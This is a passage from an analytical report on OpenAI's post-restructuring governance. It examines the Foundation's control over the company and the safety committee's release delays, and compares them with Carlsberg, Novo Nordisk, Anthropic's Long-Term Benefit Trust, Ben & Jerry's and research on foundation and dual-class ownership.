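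On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board. The nonprofit kept all its legal powers, but most of the directors who had tried to use them had left the board.

If Bebchuk and Kastiel are right, the remark about destroying the company is what one would expect from a controller with a 2% stake. The nonprofit would have lost about $1.7 billion in an $86 billion collapse, leaving aside its claim on profits above the caps, and employees and investors would have lost the rest. They could not outvote the board, but they could take their work and money elsewhere, and the board could not have governed the company without its staff.

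More equity would probably not have let the board's decision stand. A 26% stake could not by itself have stopped employees from leaving, and it would have raised the nonprofit's own loss in a collapse to about $22 billion, giving the board a stronger reason to back down. The Foundation could perhaps have offered some of its shares to persuade important employees to stay, but it would have been bidding against Microsoft.

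The episode is a weaker guide to a dispute over a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and found in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. The board also gave the public and OpenAI's staff almost no explanation. Employees might react differently if the SSC delayed one model and published evidence of the danger, because they would not be losing a chief executive whom most of them supported.

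The two-thirds rule in the company's bylaws would now make it harder to fire Altman. If the company's directors refused to do it, the Foundation could appoint others who would, but doing so would give Altman's supporters time to organize. The company also now has too many employees for Microsoft to hire them all in a weekend, although a rival could still hire the few hundred researchers who matter most. A mass departure would cost the Foundation far more than in 2023, because most of the value of its $274 billion in shares would be at risk.

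### Governance as the price of new money

Investors have also changed OpenAI's governance without a public fight, by making their money conditional on the restructuring. SoftBank, for example, could cut the $40 billion round of March 2025 to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. No investor could force the change by vote, but the nonprofit's board, which still had full control, agreed to it.

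Reuters wrote in March 2026 that the restructuring would likely help OpenAI raise more money, and OpenAI closed a $122 billion round a week later. The restructuring worked for the company, but it is also the best evidence that a charity with complete legal control may still trade away some of that control when its company needs cash.

Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. She argues more broadly that all three resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal form, because building AI takes so much capital. OpenAI's restructuring fits her argument well, but "all" is too strong, since the attorneys general stopped the plan to end nonprofit control and the company still raised its money.

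The IPO will give investors another chance to ask for concessions. They might want a narrower definition of safety, a time limit on the SSC's reviews, or a rule that the Class N rights end when the Foundation's ordinary stake falls below some level. Dilution alone would threaten the Foundation's control only if the Foundation agreed to the last of these.

A large ordinary stake makes such concessions more attractive to the Foundation. If investors valued the company 5% more highly because the Foundation gave up its Class N rights, a $1.25 trillion valuation would rise by $62.5 billion. The Foundation would gain $13.7 billion with its current stake, $3.1 billion with a 5% stake, and nothing if it had sold all its ordinary shares, unless someone paid it directly.

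A Foundation with a small stake might still be tempted to sell its control if it were poor. If it had sold its ordinary shares and spent the money, its Class N stock would be almost the only valuable thing it had left, and its directors might persuade themselves that selling control would pay for many good grants. A Foundation that had sold most of its shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere would be in the best position to refuse, though it would have to deal with the tax problem that investment income creates.

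The Foundation also depends on the company for help selling its shares. Before the IPO, it may need the company's permission to sell, and in the IPO it may want its shares included in the offering or an exception to the lock-up. The company could ask for something in return, and the same nine people would be negotiating for both sides. This dependence would gradually end as the Foundation sold its shares.

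Aguilar and Bracy, writing as members of the Eyes On OpenAI coalition, have warned investors that the Foundation could control the board without any equity. They want the SEC to pause the IPO or attach conditions to it until OpenAI has fully disclosed such risks. Investors need to know this, but the warning also gives them a reason to press for changes. The coalition wants the charity to be stronger, yet the more seriously investors take the warning, the more they will offer to have the Class N rights weakened.

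### How the Foundation has used its power so far

The clearest evidence that the Foundation uses its control is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. He said that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. In many other cases, the committee's requests for more information before its final review also delayed the release. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

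Kolter testified to this under oath and was the person best placed to know, and the delays are more than many critics expected. But he was describing his own committee's work, and OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee already had its powers before the recapitalization, so one or both delays may have come earlier. The delays at least show that releases do not go ahead automatically.

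The absence of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays cost little revenue. OpenAI expected $35 billion of revenue in 2026, or about $1.3 billion every two weeks across the whole business. A short delay to a single model would cost a fraction of that. Nobody knows how the company, its investors or the Foundation's shared directors would react to a six-month halt while competitors released similar models.

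There is no public sign that the Foundation has removed a company director to protect the mission. Its power to do so may still influence how directors behave, but the threat is not very credible when so many of them sit on both boards.

The membership of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has improved. The attorneys general required the OpenAI Foundation to have a second director who would sit only on its board by late October 2026. The Foundation appointed Christiano to that seat on 9 September, and he also joined the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

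*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the "bare minimum", and the numbers support that. OpenAI had said that an existing director would move to serving only on the Foundation's board. If that had happened in June, six of eight directors, or 75%, would have sat on both boards. Instead, OpenAI added two more shared directors and then Christiano, which left 82% on both boards.

Who is appointed to the board matters more than the report card suggests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify. Having said this publicly, he would find it awkward to approve a risky release quietly,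 and his resignation would embarrass OpenAI. His influence comes from his expertise and reputation, which don't depend on how many shares the Foundation owns.

The Foundation has been slower to fill its top staff position. In March it announced that its board was searching for an executive director. The post was still empty in early September, and the recent news on the Foundation's home page at the start of October included no appointment. It is unclear whether the Foundation has filled the post since. An executive director who answered only to the Foundation could hire oversight staff and prepare questions for the company, which part-time directors have little time to do.

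The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by early September, and the first anniversary of the recapitalization passed on 28 October. It is also unclear whether the report has appeared since. Not For Private Gain wants the report to disclose when the SSC delayed releases, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in and how many people support its work. It also asks how shared directors handled conflicts between their two roles, and what they decided as a result.

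## Evidence from other companies controlled with little or no equity

A few organizations control large companies while owning a minority of the shares or none. The most useful precedents are the ones where the controller has had to raise money, pay for grants or fight the company's managers. Two Danish foundations have done these things successfully. The independent board of an American ice cream maker has tried to do them without owning any stock and has mostly failed.

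### Carlsberg and the 51% rule

The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and it later inherited his brewery. For decades its charter required it to own at least 51% of Carlsberg's capital. This rule protected the Foundation's control but limited the company's growth, because whenever Carlsberg wanted to issue shares, either the Foundation had to buy about half of them or Carlsberg had to find the money elsewhere.

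In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation changed its ownership rule. It now has to hold only 25% of Carlsberg's capital, but still 51% of the votes. It can hold most of the votes with a minority of the capital because each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share, and the Foundation owns most of the A shares.

Carlsberg used its new freedom within a year. In 2008 it and the Dutch brewer Heineken bought Scottish & Newcastle, a British rival, for £7.8 billion. To pay for its part, Carlsberg doubled its share count by selling about 30 billion kroner (roughly $6 billion) of new B shares. The Foundation would have had to buy about 15 billion kroner of them to keep half the capital. It bought far fewer, and its stake fell from just over half to about 30%. It still has about 30% of the capital and roughly three quarters of the votes.

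The Carlsberg Foundation kept control, but the purchase turned out badly. It gave Carlsberg full ownership of Baltika, Russia's largest brewer, shortly before the Russian beer market began a long decline. The Russian state seized control of Baltika in 2023, and Carlsberg sold it the following year. Outside stockholders bore about 70% of the loss but did not have enough votes to stop the deal. A controller with a small stake can leave other stockholders with most of the loss from a bad decision, although a majority owner could easily have made the same mistake.

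Carlsberg's experience supports the view that a foundation can keep control after a very large dilution, provided that its votes do not depend on its share of the capital. The Carlsberg Foundation lowered its minimum stake but kept one, whereas OpenAI's restructuring agreements set no minimum. The OpenAI Foundation's 22% is already below Carlsberg's minimum. A minimum would guarantee the OpenAI Foundation a larger share of future profits, but it would also restrict the company's fundraising, which is why Carlsberg's foundation lowered its own.

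### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for grants

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy. Through a holding company, it has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of the votes. The gap dates from the 1970s, when the company began selling B shares to the public and left the A shares with the Foundation. As at Carlsberg, an A share has ten times the votes of a B share. The Foundation's charter forbids it to sell the A shares.

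If A shares make up a fraction *a* of the capital, their portion of the votes is:

votes = 10a / (10a + 1 − a)

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's A shares are about 24% of Novo Nordisk's capital but carry 76% of the votes. The foundation could sell every B share it owns and lose only about one percentage point of its voting power. New B shares would threaten its control only once the A shares fell to one eleventh of the capital, or about 9%. To reach that point, the company would have to issue enough B shares to multiply its total share count by 2.6. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock has no equivalent threshold at which dilution would threaten its control.

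Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Danish foundation also has a company that pays large dividends. Novo Nordisk paid about 50 billion kroner in dividends for 2024. The Danish foundation's 28% share came to about 14 billion kroner, more than the roughly 10 billion kroner (about $1.5 billion) of grants it awarded that year, so it did not have to sell any shares to cover them.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation can sell shares without reducing its percentage stake, because its holding company sells B shares into Novo Nordisk's regular share buybacks in proportion to that stake. Suppose a company has 100 shares and a foundation owns 28. The company buys back and cancels 10 shares, 2.8 of them from the foundation. The foundation now has 25.2 of 90 shares, still 28%, and has received cash. The holding company has also built up a separate investment portfolio, so the Foundation does not rely on Novo Nordisk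 alone.

OpenAI Group cannot support its Foundation this way while the company is losing money. If it became very profitable, proportional buybacks would let the Foundation fund grants and keep the same percentage stake, without the tax risk of dividends.

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace much of Novo Nordisk's board, whose directors had preferred a slower renewal. The company had lost ground to the American drug maker Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by about two thirds from its 2024 peak. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates on 14 November, with Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the Foundation, as the new chair.

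The dispute took less than a month, and the holders of the other 72% of the capital could not have stopped the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The company's staff did not threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's had in 2023. The Foundation could also make an easier case to investors because it was trying to restore the company's profits. Nobody has yet seen how investors would react if it replaced a board in order to reduce sales. The episode is strong evidence that a minority owner can use its votes, but weaker evidence that it can use them to put a public mission ahead of profit.

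### Anthropic's trust with no economic stake

Anthropic has completely separated control from ownership. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no economic rights. The holders of Anthropic's Class N stock, mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, own part of the company's value but have almost no votes, which is nearly the opposite of how OpenAI's Class N works.

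Anthropic deliberately created this gap between equity and control. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the company created Class T stock in 2023 and gave the Trust the right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The Trust can now choose four of the seven. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of that vote through one Class F share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) takes these terms from the final prospectus.

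The Class F share also keeps its percentage no matter how many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. By his share counts, the founders together own about 10% of the company and would own about 2% after their gifts, but they would still have a majority of the general vote. The Class F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

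The Trust's members are more independent of the business than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the Trust's arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Current members include Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity.

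### How firm the Trust's majority is

The Trust does not fully control one of its four board seats, called the "designated" seat. A committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for that seat, or the removal of that director without cause. Employees then decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article relaying TechCrunch. If the employees sided with managers, the Trust could be sure of only three of the seven directors.

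KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee, so an executive whom the board supervises can help send the Trust's decision to the staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This conclusion is persuasive for a dispute over the designated seat, since the founders already choose the other three directors. The OpenAI Foundation does not face this obstacle, because it appoints every director.

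It is harder to assess how easily the Trust's powers could be changed. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic's certificate of incorporation before the IPO allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several other classes. But when Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without its members' consent. Any such provision would have to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also described the Trust's rules as undisclosed.

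It is also unclear who would act if the Trust neglected its job. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that the company and sufficiently large stockholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement. It adds that stockholders might sue trustees who hurt profits, but probably not trustees who let the company do something unsafe and profitable. The OpenAI Foundation is better protected against such neglect, since two attorneys general can sue its directors on the public's behalf.

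So far the Trust has appointed directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of drug maker Novartis, in April 2026. There is no public sign that it has removed a director or fought the company over a decision. It also left one of its four seats empty after a director resigned in May. As loops notes, the Trust's appointees then made up three of six sitting directors, with the chief executive able to break ties. The seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed for its IPO in late October, so the Trust went at least five months without the board majority it had the right to appoint.

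According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the registration statement describes the Trust as having no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust can pick the people who supervise a model's release, but it has no approval right comparable to that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

### What investors accepted in Anthropic's offering

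Anthropic's IPO is the best available test of whether investors will buy shares in an AI company they cannot control. Anthropic warned in its registration statement that ordinary stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes or director elections. The public offering still raised about $81 billion, not counting extra shares the banks had the option to sell, according to Zinner, and a private sale alongside it raised another $26 billion. At the end of that week, the shares were trading about 7% above the offer price.

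OpenAI could therefore probably list with the Class N rights intact. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect, because Anthropic's investors were partly relying on founders who run the business and own a lot of its stock, while OpenAI's would have to trust a charity whose interests may differ more from theirs. No published evidence shows how much, if any, of the shortfall in Anthropic's valuation came from its governance.

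Employees and suppliers, like stockholders, can put pressure on a company with protected directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they are the greater threat when their stock gives them a large interest in future profits and an AI company cannot easily replace them. OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits this argument. Anthropic's rules add to the problem by letting employees, many of whom own stock, decide a dispute over the designated director.

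Anthropic's suppliers also have influence over it. Zinner reports that five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts set conditions on financing and payments, and Anthropic may have to take their wishes into account because it needs their chips. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. OpenAI depends on suppliers in much the same way, and neither Class N stock nor a larger ordinary stake would change that.

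### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in place at the ice cream maker. The merger contract gave this board primary responsibility for the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. The board owned no stock and had authority over the mission only because Unilever had promised to respect it.

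The arrangement caused little public conflict for two decades. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee who wanted to keep selling there. The board sued within days, but a federal judge refused to block the deal. The two sides settled that December, and the licensee kept the business.

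The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements on Gaza and other political subjects. While the case was pending, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed in December 2025. Magnum then introduced new rules for the board, including a nine-year limit on service. The rules forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving directors.

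The dispute became more bitter in 2026. In June, Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of "destroying" the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026). Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice". In September, Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported Magnum's allegation that Mittal had been abusive and discriminatory. Magnum may have had good reasons to want her out, but it had rewritten the rules on who could serve on the board that was supposed to check it.

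A federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit on 21 August (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026), so the board could still win part of its case. But almost two years after the board sued, the statements it had wanted to make were no longer timely, and several of its members were no longer on it.

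The brand's charity believed that Magnum, the ice cream company's owner, was also using money to put pressure on it. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which makes grants and depends on Magnum for its income, said in July that its operations were at risk because Magnum had cut its funding. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) also quotes Magnum's reply that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money. Whoever is right, a charity cannot plan confidently when it depends on the other side in a dispute for its funding.

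OpenAI's safety committee also relies on a contractual promise, but the Foundation is in a much stronger position than Ben & Jerry's board was, because it can replace the directors of the company that made the promise. Ben & Jerry's owner could replace the members of the board.

### Research on companies owned by foundations

Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk are famous partly because they succeeded, so they may give too favorable an impression. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his co-authors have compared larger groups of companies. Denmark suits this research because many foundations there own businesses.

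Thomsen and Caspar Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) compared the stock returns and accounting profits of foundation-owned companies with those of other companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well. This was surprising because a foundation has no personal owner who gets richer when the company does well, and ordinary theory predicts that such a company will waste money.

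*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and colleagues, found in Danish data that foundations kept their companies for longer than other owners did. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Most of this suggests patience, but replacing managers less often could also mean that the foundations tolerate poor managers.

The most relevant study for OpenAI is *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), in which Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared the performance of more than 100 foundation-owned Danish companies. They measured managerial distance, which is how separate a foundation's leadership is from the company's, partly by how far the two boards overlap. Companies with more distance performed better financially. Their explanation is that a separate foundation board judges the company as an outside owner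 would, while a board full of company insiders tends to defend its own decisions.

The OpenAI Foundation has very little of this distance, since nine of its eleven directors sit on both boards. The study cannot show that adding separate directors would improve OpenAI, because well-run foundations may be more likely to separate their boards. But its findings are consistent with what critics of OpenAI's overlapping boards expect, and they come from companies that have nothing to do with AI.

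*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also cites evidence that these companies do well when the foundation's directors identify strongly with their role as "virtual owners". It argues that Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to do so because they serve one-year terms. The OpenAI Foundation has the opposite problem, because its directors know the company well but most of them identify with it as insiders.

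Danish results do not transfer easily to the United States. A Danish foundation usually owns shares that carry both votes and a substantial part of the profits, and a state authority supervises it and must approve changes to its charter. According to the Harvard chapter, foundation-controlled companies have been rare in America since the 1970s. The studies measure profits, borrowing and survival, but not whether a foundation made its company give up profit for the public's sake, which is the hardest thing the OpenAI Foundation might have to do.

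### Research on gaps between votes and equity

American research on dual-class companies, which have shares with unequal votes, is less encouraging. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled a comprehensive list of such companies from 1995 to 2002 for *Extreme Governance* (2010). On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. The study compared each company's market value with the book value of its assets.

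Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when insiders had more of the votes. These correlations may not be causal, because founders of unusual companies may be more likely to insist on extra votes. To test this, the study used factors that predict whether a company adopts unequal votes but should not otherwise affect its value, such as whether the company bears a family's name. The estimated effects were about the same size, but the statistical evidence for them was weaker.

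Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found a likely reason in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009). As the gap between insiders' votes and equity widened, chief executives earned more and made more acquisitions that lowered the share price. Investors also valued each dollar of the company's cash less, presumably because they expected insiders to misuse some of it.

Lichtenberg reports contrary data from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Technology companies that went public with unequal votes since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class of stock trailed by 2.4 points. Both sets of results can be right, because strong companies can more easily persuade investors to accept weak votes, and the harm from an entrenched controller may take longer than three years to appear. *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*,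 by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, supports this explanation. It finds that companies with unequal votes start with a higher valuation than similar companies with one class of stock and lose the advantage as they age.

The gap between the OpenAI Foundation's control and its equity is far larger than is usual in these studies. The Foundation can appoint the whole board with about 22% of the equity, a gap of about 78 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for the average company in *Extreme Governance*. If it sold all its ordinary shares, the gap would be 100 points. The insiders in the American studies were mostly founders, families and managers, not charities. The research therefore gives investors a reason to worry about a shrinking stake, but it does not show that the Foundation would misuse its control in the same way.

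### The features that protected control

Votes or appointment rights in a company's charter have been more reliable than promises in a contract. The controller's income affects whether it can afford a dispute, and its independence affects whether it has people willing to start one.

| Feature | Danish foundations | Anthropic's Trust | Ben & Jerry's board | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
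| Legal basis of control | Company charter. Held under strain | Company charter. Untested in a conflict | Contract. Mostly failed | **Has it in part:** charter for directors, contract for safety decisions |
| Independent income | Yes, from dividends and, at Novo Nordisk, other investments | No economic rights in the company | No. The related charity says the owner cut its funding | **Lacks it:** needs to sell shares or borrow, and uses the company's staff |
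| Directors separate from the company's | Partly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's chair also chairs the company | Yes | Partly. The owner changed the rules on who could serve | **Mostly lacks it:** nine of eleven sit on both boards |
| Outside enforcer | Yes, a state authority | Weak. Mainly the company and large stockholders | No public enforcer. The board had to sue | **Has it:** two attorneys general |
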